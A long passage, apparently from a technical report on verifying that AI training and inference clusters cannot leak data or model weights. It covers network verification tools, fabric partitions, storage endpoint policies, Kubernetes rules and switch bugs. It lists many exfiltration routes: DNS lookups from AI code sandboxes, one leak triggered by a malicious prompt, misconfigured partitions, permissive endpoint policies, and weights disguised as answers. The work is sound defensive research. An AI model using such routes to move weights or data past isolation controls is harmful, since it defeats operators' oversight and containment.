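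An operator can also ask whether traffic always passes through a particular device. Batfish adds one bit to the packet. The bit starts at 0 and becomes 1 when the packet crosses that device. If an inference cluster must send everything through an inspection firewall, any packet that gets outside with the bit at 0 has bypassed the firewall.

By default, Batfish limits these searches to likely addresses and starting points, because engineers who ask whether a machine can reach a service don't want results about connections that fail because the machine forged its source address. The defaults depend on the kind of query, and some are meant for security checks. But a program that has taken over a GPU machine can forge its source address, so an auditor checking isolation should set the range of headers and starting points explicitly.

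### Datalog and the rewrite

The original Batfish used Datalog to simulate routing. Tiros can use Datalog comfortably because a VPC's routes are already in the snapshot, but Batfish had to work out which of many competing routes would win. Brown and colleagues ran into several difficulties:

- Routing filters can contain arithmetic and text patterns, which were hard or impossible to express in Datalog.
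- BGP's choices depend on OSPF's, so it is quicker to finish OSPF first. The Datalog engine chose its own order and often had to redo the BGP work.
- The engine kept every intermediate route in memory, including those that had already lost to better ones.
- Without control over the order, some simulations gave different results from run to run or never settled.

The team rewrote the simulation in Java, and in early 2018 it replaced the solvers that checked the forwarding tables with BDDs. On a campus network of 75 devices, the simulation became 1,500 times as fast and the checking 12 times as fast. The team then timed the new version on 11 real networks, using a MacBook:

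| Network | Devices | Routes | Reading the files (s) | Simulating routing (s) | Preparing the packet sets (s) | One destination query (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 75 | 69,000 | 11.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Data centre | 124 | 151,000 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Data centre | 139 | 262,000 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Two linked data centres | 205 | 35,000 | 8.8 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
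| Data centre | 211 | 301,000 | 9.1 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| AWS and own equipment | 217 | 14,000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Backbone | 244 | 774,000 | 13.5 | 11.9 | 1.4 | 16.5 |
| Data centre | 268 | 165,000 | 12.7 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Backbone and data centres | 1,095 | 473,000 | 16.6 | 11.9 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| Data centre | 1,283 | 180,000 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Data centre | 2,735 | 15,947,000 | 71.6 | 200.6 | 19.0 | 52.7 |

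A destination query finds every source that can reach a given destination and the packets each source can use. On the largest network, preparation and 100 of these queries together take just under five minutes, which is fast enough to run before every configuration change. This is a large improvement on the January 2018 version, which Lopes and Rybalchenko could not scale beyond 2,000 routers with 100 gigabytes of memory.

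Verifying larger networks takes more than one computer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a version of Batfish that divides the work among several servers. Their paper, *S2*, reports that it can verify a network with 10,000 routers and a billion routes within two hours.

### What Batfish supports

Batfish supports several technologies that matter to AI clusters. These include SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches, and VXLAN, which NVIDIA's 2025 design uses to separate networks that share switches. Batfish also supports EVPN, an extension of BGP that switches use to locate the machines on each virtual network. The 1,283-device data centre in the table uses EVPN. Batfish can analyse AWS networks too, so an operator with some machines in its own building and others at AWS can check both parts and the link between them in one model.

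Oracle built its cloud's Network Path Analyzer on Batfish, and more than 50 companies have used the tool, according to a talk by one of its creators, Ratul Mahajan (*Network verification: Lessons learned and outlook*). A company called Intentionet did much of the development. By 2023, all of Brown's coauthors on the paper had also joined AWS. Researchers still build on Batfish. For example, *CB-VER* (Zhang, Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues, 2026) uses it to read Cisco and Juniper files.

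Batfish can support a technology without supporting every command that a manufacturer offers for it. The operator of a new cluster can choose settings that Batfish handles well. Brown and colleagues report that some engineers already do this when they design networks.

### How closely the model matches real devices

All these results depend on model fidelity, or how closely Batfish's model matches what the devices do. Brown and colleagues found that most of their modelling errors came from device behaviour that manufacturers had never documented. They rarely saw problems caused by software updates changing the meaning of a command, though many people expect them.

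A router's configuration file may apply a filter to a neighbour's routes without defining that filter. The router could then accept all of those routes or none, and the manual doesn't specify which. If Batfish models the router as accepting none but the real router accepts them all, a default route can enter the real cluster without appearing in the simulated one. Batfish can list filters that are referenced but never defined, and an isolation team should resolve every entry on that list before trusting a reachability result.

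Devices also differ in the order in which they process packets, and Mahajan points out in *The bane of network operations* that a simple model doesn't specify when address translation and firewalling happen. For example, if a firewall rule denies packets from 10.20.0.0/16, a device that applies the rule before translation blocks the GPU machines' packets. A device that translates first lets them through, because their source address is already 198.51.100.4 when the rule is applied. If the model assumed the first order for a device that uses the second, the analysis would wrongly report that the cluster is isolated. The Batfish team had to extend its general model whenever it found a device with a new order, and every extension risked introducing bugs into the analyses that used the model.

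By 2019, the team was looking for such errors systematically. Engineers build small test networks that run real device software in an emulator, using both recommended settings and deliberate departures from them. They record the routes that the devices compute and the results of test packets, then check that Batfish predicts the same routes and results from the same files. The team keeps the recordings in a library and repeats the comparison every day as Batfish's code changes.

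When the team takes on a new network, it makes the same comparison with data from the live devices. A cluster operator could also do this, which would give an auditor evidence about the cluster's own equipment. Lopes and Rybalchenko compared their simulator with several thousand production routers and found that Cisco and Arista routers record different paths when they combine several address ranges into one. They also found a firmware bug that put wrong next hops into a router's forwarding table. No model of the configuration could have predicted that bug, because the settings were correct.

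The Batfish team also tests the tool by comparing two engines. One computes sets of packets with BDDs, and the other follows a single packet at a time. The team takes sample packets from the first engine's results and runs them through the second. It then picks random packets that match each line of the forwarding tables, follows them with the second engine, and checks that the first gives the same results.

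This exposed errors in handling address translation and routes that leak between VRFs, which are separate routing tables on one device. VRF errors are especially relevant to isolation because operators use VRFs to keep networks apart. But both engines start from the same simulated forwarding tables, so their results can match and still be wrong about the real network.

Brown and colleagues say that users now rarely report modelling problems, but acknowledge that their approach "does not guarantee that models match reality". Few users would notice an open path that Batfish had reported as closed, so the rarity of reports is weaker evidence that its isolation results are correct. Emulating the whole network with real switch software would remove much of the guesswork, but it would take much more computing power.

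### Exits that appear only under some conditions

Even with a perfect model, Batfish's results hold only for the environment the user supplied. Suppose a cluster has two border routers. All outbound traffic goes to the one with the lower OSPF metric, where an ACL blocks it. The backup router has no ACL. While every link is working, neither Batfish nor a live test finds a path out of the cluster. If the first router fails, OSPF sends the traffic to the backup, which lets it leave the cluster.

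Outside neighbours can also create a path out of the cluster by announcing a route. In the example cluster, after the clock fix, the ACL permits GPU machines to send files to the storage servers in 10.30.0.0/24. Suppose the cluster has a direct link to another network, and that network announces 10.30.0.0/25, the lower half of the storage range. If the border router accepts the announcement and passes it on, switches inside the cluster will use it instead of their own route because it is more specific. Packets addressed to 10.30.0.1 through 10.30.0.127 will then leave the cluster.

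The corrected ACL lets these packets through because each has a permitted destination and port. A machine on the other network could pose as the storage server and collect the data the GPU machines save, unless the storage software checks the server's identity. The earlier proof that no packet could leave was correct for the routing table in the snapshot, but the announcement changed the table.

Batfish can test such cases one at a time, which is practical for a few likely failures but not for all of them. The largest network in the table has 40,126 links. Simulating the failure of each link in turn would take the same laptop about 93 days, and every pair of failures about 5,000 years. There are far too many possible announcements to list.

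### Checking every condition at once

Minesweeper, which Beckett, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification*, introduced, makes the environment part of the formula. Whether each link has failed becomes an unknown, and so does every announcement from an outside neighbour. Minesweeper doesn't simulate any rounds. It describes what a settled network looks like and asks an SMT solver to find one with a leak. For an isolation query, the main conditions would be:

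```
number of failed links ≤ k
AND every router's chosen route is the best one available to it
AND a packet from a GPU machine reaches the outside
```

If the formula is satisfiable, the solver returns the failures, the announcements and the packet that together produce the leak. The formula also covers every stable state, so the check doesn't depend on knowing which one the real network will settle into.

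An "unsatisfiable" result doesn't always mean that a cluster is isolated. Beckett and colleagues explain that a network with no stable state also gives this result, because the formula describes only stable states. The formula therefore doesn't cover the other paths that packets may briefly take while routes are changing. It also has only one packet header, on the assumption that ordinary routers don't rewrite packets. The same assumption made the example cluster look isolated when its NAT gateway was leaking, so a network with address translation needs another tool for that part.

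Minesweeper found 120 violations of four properties in 152 networks that had been running for years at a large cloud provider. In a version of the paper that covers two of these properties, 67 of the violations concerned the interfaces administrators use to control the routers. An outside neighbour could announce a route to such an interface's address and divert its traffic, much as in the storage example.

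They were also small, with 2 to 25 routers each, and Minesweeper checked each of them in well under a second. Its formula gets much harder to solve as a network grows. Tang, Beckett and colleagues (2022), in *LIGHTYEAR*, compared Minesweeper with their own tool, Lightyear. Zhang and colleagues compared a reimplementation of its method with their tool, CB-VER:

| Test | Minesweeper's method | Newer tool |
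|---|---|---|
| Network in which every router has a BGP link to every other | 40 routers: no result in two hours | Lightyear: 100 routers in 5.5 minutes |
| Fat tree that must block certain routes from an outsider | 180 routers: no result in 24 hours | CB-VER: 2,000 routers within 20 minutes |
| Internet2, a research network with 10 internal routers and 283 outside neighbours | No result in 24 hours | CB-VER: 74 seconds |

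The newer tools are faster because they check one router or link at a time, as Microsoft's RCDC does with forwarding tables, but someone has to write down what should be true at each one. For an isolated cluster, an operator using Lightyear might state that border routers accept only a short list of routes from outside, and that internal links carry only those routes and routes to the cluster's own addresses. Lightyear then checks every routing filter against these statements. If all the checks pass, no forbidden route can enter, whatever the neighbours announce. This holds even when links or routers fail, because Lightyear has already checked every filter that a forbidden route would have to pass.

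Tang and colleagues used Lightyear on a major cloud provider's network, which had hundreds of routers and tens of thousands of BGP connections. Checking each property took at most 15 minutes. One test resembles cluster isolation, because the provider reuses private addresses in different regions and traffic for those addresses must stay within its region. Routers enforce this by tagging each route with its region. Lightyear found one router with a tag that was missing from the provider's records, and the operators confirmed that the error could have redirected traffic.

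Lightyear examines only BGP, so it would miss a manually configured default route. It also can't prove properties that depend on which of several routes a router prefers. CB-VER can, and it also calculates how many links can fail with a property still guaranteed to hold. Its test specifications were 22 to 61 lines of code, although some took two or three attempts. Zhang and colleagues proved the method sound in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proof doesn't cover the translation of configuration files into the model, which CB-VER leaves to Batfish.

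*Diagnosing and Repairing Distributed Routing Configurations Using Selective Symbolic Simulation* presents S2Sim, a tool that finds routing configuration errors and suggests how to repair them. It can also handle virtual networks that run on top of physical ones.

An AI cluster should be easier to check than a cloud provider's network, because it needs few outside neighbours. If its border routers accept no routes from outside, the neighbours' announcements no longer matter, and an auditor can confirm that the routers reject them by checking a handful of filters. Link failures can still move traffic to another exit, but the operator can deal with this by putting the same ACL on every link that crosses the boundary, including the backups.

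## AI cluster traffic that these tools do not model

Tiros, SecGuru and Batfish use a packet's IP header to work out where the packet can go. Much of the data that accelerators exchange has no IP header, because it travels on fabrics with their own addresses and rules. Traffic to permitted services has an IP header, but the header doesn't show whose storage account will receive a file or what a name lookup contains. Operators control all this traffic through settings that an auditor can check, but only with other tools.

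A cluster can have several fabrics. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* describes how its Infra Controller, software for dividing a cluster among tenants, handles Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink. Each fabric has its own isolation mechanism, which operators verify separately, so a check that finds no problems on Ethernet does not show that InfiniBand or NVLink is isolated.

### InfiniBand partitions

Many AI clusters use InfiniBand to connect accelerators in different racks. A central program, the subnet manager, discovers every device, gives it a local address and sets up the switches' routing tables. It also assigns each machine's port to one or more partitions, which are groups of ports that may exchange packets.

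NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* explains that almost every packet carries a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the other marks the sender as a full or limited member. A packet gets through if this is true:

```
the sender's and receiver's 15-bit partition numbers match
AND  (the sender is a full member  OR  the receiver is a full member)
```

Two limited members therefore can't communicate with each other, but either can communicate with a full member.

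The receiving machine's network adapter checks the partition key. The switch port connected to the machine checks it too, but only if an administrator has turned on switch enforcement. An auditor should confirm that setting, because without it the only check happens inside the tenants' machines. The subnet manager's own packets are exempt from partitioning and rely on a separate management key. Anyone who took over the subnet manager could change every partition.

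According to NVIDIA's *Partitioning*, part of the manual for its fabric manager, UFM, every machine's port starts as a full member of a default partition. Putting two tenants in separate partitions doesn't isolate them if both remain full members of that default partition. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* advises operators to make the machines limited members of it.

That stops the machines from reaching each other through the default partition, but they can still reach its full members. Those include any routers, which connect InfiniBand networks, and any gateways, which connect InfiniBand to Ethernet. An operator with either device has to check what it forwards. Without a router or gateway, InfiniBand packets can't leave the fabric, so a misconfigured partition can expose data only to another tenant.

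That can still be enough to get data out. Suppose two companies rent machines in the same cluster, one with no internet access and the other with an ordinary connection. If a misconfigured partition connects their machines, one of the second company's machines can relay the first company's data to the internet.

None of the reachability tools described so far models InfiniBand partitions. The membership rule is simple, though, and an operator could add it to the Datalog rules for chains of connections:

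```
canConnect(A, B) ← inPartition(A, P) AND inPartition(B, P) AND fullMember(A, P)
canConnect(A, B) ← inPartition(A, P) AND inPartition(B, P) AND fullMember(B, P)
```

The search could then find a path that starts on InfiniBand and leaves over Ethernet.

NVIDIA's Infra Controller does a narrower check. It compares the intended and actual membership of InfiniBand partitions every 60 seconds by default, according to NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Partitioning*, then adds missing machines and removes unexpected ones. A current accelerator can send 0.2 terabytes a second between racks, so it could send 12 terabytes through a wrong partition before the next comparison. The Infra Controller also can't detect a mistake in the intended membership. If a tenant asks to add the wrong machine to a partition, the software adds it and reports that everything matches.

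NVIDIA says UFM now offers ready-made security profiles that set up partition keys and continuously validate them. The optional static topology file may be more useful to an auditor. It lists the device that should be connected to each switch port, and the subnet manager can isolate any device that isn't listed.

### RDMA over Ethernet

AI clusters use InfiniBand mainly for remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine move data directly into another's memory, including GPU memory. RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE) does the same on Ethernet equipment. Its current version, RoCEv2, sends the data in UDP packets to port 4791.

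RoCEv2 packets have IP headers and follow ordinary routes, so they can leave the cluster wherever the Ethernet network has a way out. Batfish can model those routes if it supports the switches, and an ACL on a switch can block the traffic. A firewall in a machine's operating system generally can't block it, because the network adapter sends RDMA data without going through that system. Oracle, which has built large GPU clusters on RoCE, warns that RDMA makes the adapters part of the attack surface and that a cloud provider should assume its tenants will probe them.

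The switches' configuration files may not contain all the rules that isolate tenants. NVIDIA's Infra Controller separates tenants on data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors. Each virtual network has its own routing table (VRF) on the card, and routes don't pass between VRFs unless someone configures them to. If the card's configuration is unknown, the card stays on an administrative network that carries no tenant traffic. A model of the cluster has to include these cards' settings to represent the separation between tenants.

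### Amazon's Elastic Fabric Adapter

AWS's Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) is a device for fast traffic between machines. It uses an Amazon protocol called SRD instead of TCP or UDP. AWS's *Elastic Fabric Adapter for AI/ML and HPC workloads on Amazon EC2* states that EFA traffic isn't routable and can't cross between VPCs or Availability Zones, which are separate groups of data centres within a Region. But the standard EFA interface includes a second device for ordinary IP traffic, which can follow any route in the VPC. An EFA-only interface lacks that second device and has no IP address.

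Neither of AWS's analyzers covers EFA traffic. AWS notes that Network Access Analyzer is limited to TCP and UDP. According to AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works*, that product supports only resources with an IPv4 address, so it can't analyse an EFA-only interface.

EFA traffic had to stay within one subnet of a VPC until July 2024, when AWS (2024) announced support for traffic between subnets in the same Availability Zone. If an operator puts GPU machines in a subnet without a route out, those machines' EFA traffic may now reach a machine in another subnet that does have a route out.

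Security groups still restrict which machines can communicate with each other. According to AWS's *Create and attach an Elastic Fabric Adapter to an Amazon EC2 instance*, an EFA needs a security group that allows all traffic to and from its own members. An auditor can list the machines in that group and check whether any could relay traffic to the outside.

### NVLink

NVLink lets GPUs share memory. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* says that a partition stays within one NVLink domain, either a single NVL72 rack or two NVL36 racks cabled together. It also says that several tenants can have partitions in the same domain and that the NVLink switches' control plane keeps the partitions apart.

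No reachability tool described so far models NVLink, but NVLink's effect on egress is limited because its links don't extend beyond the NVLink domain. A misconfigured partition could expose one tenant's data to another tenant in the same rack. If one company uses the whole rack, it may not need partitions. NVIDIA warns that NVLink partitioning doesn't isolate storage or other networks, so machines in separate NVLink partitions can still be connected through those.

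### A private route to a stranger's storage

Suppose the operator of the example cluster moves it to AWS, removes every gateway and keeps its files in Amazon S3, AWS's object storage service. The GPU machines reach S3 through a VPC endpoint. Reachability Analyzer correctly finds no path to the internet, but a program on a GPU machine may still be able to copy the model weights to a stranger's AWS account.

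S3 keeps files in named containers called buckets, and customers' buckets share the same service addresses. The bucket name is in the encrypted part of the request. Uploads to the operator's bucket and to a thief's bucket can therefore have the same source, destination, protocol and port. A reachability query depends only on those fields, so it returns the same result for both uploads.

An endpoint policy can distinguish them because AWS applies it to the request, not the packet. But if the operator doesn't attach one, AWS attaches a default policy that gives everyone full access to every resource, as AWS's *Control access to VPC endpoints using endpoint policies* explains. Reachability Analyzer's list of path components includes endpoints but not their policies.

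AWS describes two ways in which a developer could take data out. The developer could set up a personal bucket that accepts the company's credentials, or bring personal credentials into the company's network and use those. AWS's sample endpoint policy amounts to this:

```
allow the request IF
      the caller belongs to our organisation
AND   the bucket belongs to our organisation
```

Checking only the caller would block personal credentials but still let company credentials reach a personal bucket that accepts them. AWS also suggests a policy on the company's own identities that limits which buckets they can use, whatever network they connect from. That policy doesn't affect outsiders' credentials, so the endpoint still needs its own policy.

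The policy needs exceptions because SageMaker AI, AWS's service for building and running models, fetches pre-trained models from buckets that AWS owns, and a business partner may own a bucket that contains training data. The sample policy ties the partner's bucket to the partner's account number. If it named only the bucket, the partner could delete the bucket, a stranger could create another with the same name, and the policy would allow access to it. The sample's exceptions allow every action, which is more than a training cluster needs if it only reads the partner's data.

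Some endpoints can't have a policy. AWS allows full access through an endpoint if the service doesn't support policies or if another company runs the service. Alibaba Cloud's *Endpoint policies* describes similar defaults. Only object storage and one AI product support custom policies on the type of endpoint that covers most Alibaba Cloud services. Operators should remove any endpoint they can't restrict, or add it to the list of exits.

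The operator's own storage buckets need checking as well. If outsiders can read one of them, a program in the cluster can leak a file by saving it there, and the endpoint policy will allow the upload.

Solvers can also check access policies, because a policy is a set of logical conditions. An auditor could use a solver to check whether the endpoint policy allows any request to a bucket outside the organisation. An "unsatisfiable" result would mean that it allows none. If reachability analysis also showed that the endpoint is the only exit, the two results together would rule out uploads to outside buckets. *Toward a Query-Driven Approach for Formal Verification of Cloud Security Configuration* (Pizzato, Bringhenti and colleagues, 2026) reports that SMT-based tools for checking access control on AWS already exist.

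### Name lookups and other support services

To turn a name into an address, a program sends a DNS lookup to a server called a resolver, which passes the lookup to outside servers if it doesn't know the answer. A lookup can therefore carry data out even when no packet from the cluster can leave directly. In a VPC, AWS normally provides the resolver, so lookups can get out even if the customer has attached no gateway.

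Two AI products were revealed in 2026 to have this weakness. Both run code for AI systems in sandboxes, which are meant to isolate that code from everything else.

AWS advertised the Sandbox mode of its Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter as offering "complete isolation with no external access", according to the security company BeyondTrust (2026). In March, BeyondTrust's researchers showed that DNS lookups still worked in this mode. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, they used these lookups to extract whole files, including credentials and financial information, while the sandbox still reported that network access was disabled.

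AWS initially treated this as intended behaviour and changed its documentation, which now describes "limited external network access". BeyondTrust reports that AWS had closed the route by 22 April. AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, a compliance rule that customers can run, fails both Sandbox mode and unrestricted public access.

After the disclosure, one security specialist advised customers to move sensitive work to another mode, which runs the code inside the customer's own VPC. But the blog haitmg.pl (2026) reported that this mode had the same weakness on 26 April unless the customer had also set up a DNS firewall, which filters lookups by name. The VPC came with a DNS resolver, through which the code could still reach the outside.

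The other product was ChatGPT. OpenAI designed its environment for running code and analysing data to block direct outbound internet access, but researchers found that DNS lookups could send users' messages and the contents of uploaded files out of it. Salmon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT flaw let hackers steal data via DNS queries* that a single malicious prompt could trigger the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had misused it.

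In both cases, a query for packets travelling directly from the sandbox to the internet could have found none. The operator also has to check whether the resolver forwards lookups, and for which names. A training cluster usually needs only a short, fixed list of names, so its resolver can answer from that list and forward nothing.

Other support services can carry data out, as the example cluster's clock rule and package mirror did. Log messages are a particular risk if an outside monitoring company receives them, because programs control their contents and large volumes are normal. Software that checks its licence online may report details of the machine and how people use it.

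The safest arrangement is to run each service inside the boundary, where it uses only what it already stores. For example, the mirror can store approved packages in advance, and logs can stay in the cluster until someone reviews them. A reachability query can then confirm that the servers have no network path out of the boundary.

The cluster's permissions on each service also matter. In one of damocelj's designs for an isolated Azure cluster, the operator has the container registry build a software image, and the registry downloads the model weights from the internet during the build. The cluster only needs to fetch finished images, so its credentials shouldn't let it start builds.

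### Containers and their own network rules

Many AI clusters run their software under Kubernetes, which groups one or more containers (packaged programs) into a pod with a shared IP address. Pods from different projects can run on the same machine, so a rule about the machine's traffic may be too coarse to separate the projects.

Operators can restrict pods with Kubernetes network policies. A policy selects pods by their labels, such as "training", and lists the pods, address ranges and ports they may use. Unlike the rules in an ACL, policies have no order:

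```
a pod may send a packet IF
      no policy restricts the pod's outbound traffic
OR    at least one policy that does restrict it permits the packet
```

A pod with no outbound policy can send anything, and adding a second policy to a restricted pod can only widen what it may send. The receiving pod may have its own policies on inbound traffic. A separate program, the network plugin, enforces network policies. If the plugin doesn't support them, Kubernetes still accepts the policies, but they have no effect.

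These rules sit above the VPC, and checking one layer doesn't check the other. Packets between two pods on the same machine usually never reach the VPC, so a VPC query can't show whether a policy keeps those pods apart. Many clusters also replace a pod's address with the machine's address when a packet leaves, so a VPC firewall that lets one pod reach an outside server lets every pod on that machine reach it. Network policies don't show whether the VPC has a default route, and they often don't apply to pods that use the machine's own network connection.

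Kubernetes also chooses which machine runs each pod. Suppose the example cluster's GPU subnet has no route out, but Kubernetes manages both the GPU machines and the package mirror's machine. A pod with access to the training files could start on the mirror's machine and use its internet connection. The VPC query about the GPU subnet would still be correct, because the pod isn't in that subnet. The operator has to restrict where sensitive pods can run, or run the query from every machine that Kubernetes could choose for them.

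Pizzato and colleagues describe three tools for checking network policies. Kano represents the policies as matrices, while NPV uses symbolic execution, which follows unknown inputs through the rules. Verikube uses an SMT solver and can check rules about the content of requests as well as addresses and ports, but it supports only the Cilium network plugin.

Their own tool uses Z3 to check network policies together with access permissions. An administrator can ask, for example, whether any user is allowed to run commands inside a pod that can communicate with an outside address. Answering this requires both kinds of setting, because the permissions specify who can run commands in the pod and the network policy specifies which connections the pod can make.

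Pizzato and colleagues' tool doesn't yet model storage volumes. Two pods that share a volume can exchange files without a direct connection, so the operator has to check shared volumes separately. The researchers tested the solver on artificial clusters with 1,000 users, 1,000 roles, 1,000 IP addresses and 1,200 other resources. On a laptop, it answered 40,000 queries in less than 15 minutes, or under 23 milliseconds each on average, but used just over 30 gigabytes of memory. They consider these clusters harder to analyze than most real ones, which typically have a few hundred pods.

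### Answers as an exit

A training cluster can bring most of these services inside its boundary, but an inference cluster must always send its answers out. To check that they can leave only through the AI gateway, the operator can exclude the gateway from the model and repeat the query, as with a firewall. If the query returns no path out, no answer in the model can bypass the gateway. This matters because Guo and Tomlinson put many of the controls on answers at the gateway, including filters for sensitive information, rate limits and a count of the tokens (small pieces of text) that each user consumes.

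Reachability verification can't show that an inference gateway's controls against theft of model weights work. A harmless answer and one that contains part of the weights can have identical headers, since both go from the gateway to a customer over the same connection. Telling them apart requires inspecting the content, and even that may not be enough, because an attacker who controls the inference server can disguise stolen data as an ordinary answer. A cap on output volume would limit how much data gets out, even if it is disguised.

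The operator can also prevent the gateway from opening connections, so that it sends data only to customers who have connected to it. Batfish can check this restriction by modelling the firewall's record of open connections. The restriction stops a program from sending data to an arbitrary destination, but a thief can still receive data by becoming a customer.

Some inference clusters need additional outbound paths. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system looks up documents before it answers, sometimes in databases outside the cluster. Guo and Tomlinson add that AI agents may exchange data with external systems. Each lookup or exchange sends out a request that the model may have written.

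If an agent can browse the whole web, the list of permitted exits has to include almost every public address on port 443, so a reachability check proves very little about where data can go. The operator can instead route these requests through a proxy, a server that opens web connections on the agent's behalf. The tool can then verify that the GPU machines can reach only the proxy, but someone still has to decide which sites the proxy may contact and what it may send them.

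| Type of traffic | What configures it | Which tool models it | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand | Subnet manager | None of the reachability tools; NVIDIA's software compares intended with actual partitions | Default partition, switch enforcement, routers and gateways |
| RDMA over Ethernet (RoCEv2) | Switches and network cards | Batfish, where it supports the equipment | Rules on DPUs |
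| Elastic Fabric Adapter | VPC settings and security groups | Neither AWS analyzer | Machines in the same security group that have a way out |
| NVLink | Control plane of the NVLink switches | None of the reachability tools | Which tenants share a domain |
| Cloud storage | Endpoints, endpoint policies and bucket policies | AWS's analyzers, as far as the endpoint; access-policy tools for the rest | Exceptions in the policy and outsiders' access to the operator's buckets |
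| Name lookups | Resolver and DNS firewall | None for lookups that a resolver forwards | Which names the resolver forwards |
| Clock, logs, licences and packages | Each service's own settings | Reachability tools, as far as the server | What the server sends on, and to whom |
| Traffic between pods | Kubernetes network policies and the network plugin | Kano, Verikube, NPV and similar tools | VPC routes, shared volumes and where pods can run |
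| Model answers | AI gateway | Reachability tools, for the path only | Content and volume of the answers |
| Agents' requests | Proxy and its list of sites | Reachability tools, as far as the proxy | Permitted sites and what the requests contain |

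## Failures below the configuration layer

A reachability tool works from a network's settings, so its results hold only if the equipment carries out those settings. When the operator of the example cluster deletes the default route, the change has to pass through the switch's operating system and driver before it reaches the chip that forwards packets. A fault at any of these stages could leave the route in use, even though the configuration snapshot would no longer include it.

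| Part | What a clean result assumes about it |
|---|---|
| Switch software | It reads each setting the way the tool's model does |
| Switch chip | Its tables match the software's tables, and it has no other behaviour |
| Hypervisor and virtual switch | Machines on one server can't exchange data behind the network's back |
| Programmable network card | It enforces the rules that the operator wrote |
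| Firmware | Nobody has altered it, and it has no exploitable flaws |
| Management controller | It doesn't carry data from the server to the out-of-band network |
| Cables and radio | The real links match the recorded ones |
| Physical hardware | Nobody can read secrets from its timing or its emissions |

### Switches that misapply their settings

Google's tool SwitchV compares a switch with a formal model of how the switch should behave. *SwitchV* (Dak Albab, DiLorenzo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the tool found 154 bugs during the development of two sets of switch software. Of these, 128 were in the switch software, two were in the hardware, and 24 were in the models and testing tools.

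One of the bugs could have defeated an attempt to isolate a cluster. The software that programs the chip couldn't delete a default route while the same VRF contained other routes. A cluster's machines need other routes to reach each other, so the example operator's deletion would have failed on that switch. If nobody noticed the failure, the configuration would show no default route, but the chip would still use one.

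Another bug reversed the bytes of the destination address when the switch wrapped one packet inside another. The address of the example cluster's clock server, 10.30.0.5, would become 5.0.30.10, a public address. A switch with a default route would send that packet towards the internet.

Chips can also behave in ways that no setting controls. Midway through development, Google changed the chip in its switch, and bugs reappeared in components that had already passed their tests. Routers lower a packet's time-to-live counter by one at each hop so that lost packets don't circulate forever. The new chip intercepted every packet whose counter had reached 0 or 1 and passed it to the control software, even when the rules required something else. A chip can therefore override the rules an auditor has read, although this particular behaviour doesn't by itself let traffic leave the cluster.

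An update can also change how a switch reads its settings. *Microsoft Runs a Simulation of the Entire Azure Network to Prevent Outages* (Branscombe, 2017) describes a manufacturer that changed its ACL format in a new software version without documenting the change. The Batfish team rarely saw such problems, but a single misread ACL at the boundary could open a path out of the cluster.

### Testing a switch against a model

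SwitchV's models are written in P4, a language for describing how a switch processes packets. A model has about 1,000 lines, while the software on a switch has more than 10 million. SwitchV uses the model for two kinds of test.

SwitchV runs two tests on a switch. One sends the switch about 50,000 changes to its tables, some of them deliberately invalid, and checks that it accepts and rejects the right ones. The other uses the solver Z3 to construct a packet for every table entry that a packet can reach. SwitchV sends each packet to the real switch and to a simulator running a model of the switch, then compares the outputs. The tables usually come from Google's production network. For a model with 798 entries, constructing the packets took 413 seconds and testing them took 58 seconds, so engineers can repeat the test every night.

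A cluster operator could load the border switches' real tables into a spare switch of the same type and test it as SwitchV does, with one packet per table entry. The test would include the deny rules, which legitimate traffic never triggers. But Dak Albab and colleagues didn't design SwitchV to find security bugs, and one packet per entry can miss a fault that affects only some packets.

*Automated Switch Validation with Path-Complete Testing at Scale* (Nagy and Kheradmand, 2025) describes a switch that correctly handled IPv4 packets that matched an ACL entry but mishandled IPv6 packets that matched the same entry. Google's engineers caught the bug by luck, and a test with one IPv4 packet would have missed it.

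They propose testing every combination of entries that a packet can match. In the example cluster, the corrected ACL has four rules and the routing table has four lines, which makes 16 combinations. Only seven are possible, because a packet that matches one of the three permit rules can match only one route, while a packet that matches the final deny rule can match any of the four. If a packet that matches both the deny rule and the default route gets through, the cluster isn't isolated.

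On a real switch, two tables with 3,000 and 2,000 entries have six million combinations, although many are impossible. For one set of tables with about 800 entries, working out the possible paths took eight hours and produced two million test packets, which would have taken more than two days to run. Nagy and Kheradmand cut this to seven minutes and 20,000 packets by merging entries that perform the same type of action.

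Merging relies on the assumption that similar entries trigger the same bugs. That is reasonable for finding software faults, but merging could leave a single corrupted entry untested. An isolation team should therefore exempt the boundary's rules and routes from merging, which is practical if there are few of them.

By October 2025, Google's tools had found more than 300 bugs. *P4 Based Automated Reasoning for the Networking Masses* (Smolka and DiLorenzo, 2024) reports that Google had used the method for every type of switch deployed in its data centres since 2020, and that fewer than five bugs had escaped it. Like the error reports from Batfish's users, these counts may leave out bugs that let extra packets through.

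The same P4 models may eventually improve reachability verification itself. Google's internal system for checking whether its network obeys its routing policies relies on a separate, incomplete simulation of the switches. Nagy and Kheradmand propose replacing that simulation with the P4 models. Network-wide proofs would then use models that engineers had already tested against real switches.

### Emulating a whole network

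SwitchV tests one switch at a time, but some faults appear only when many switches exchange routes. Microsoft built CrystalNet to find these faults. *CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) presents the tool as a way to validate changes to a large network before engineers make them.

CrystalNet runs the manufacturers' real switch software in containers and virtual machines, connected by virtual links in the same layout as the production network. It loads the real configurations and feeds in real routes. Engineers can log in to the emulated switches, read their routing tables and send test packets with the same commands they use on the live network. Devices outside the emulated area are simple stand-ins.

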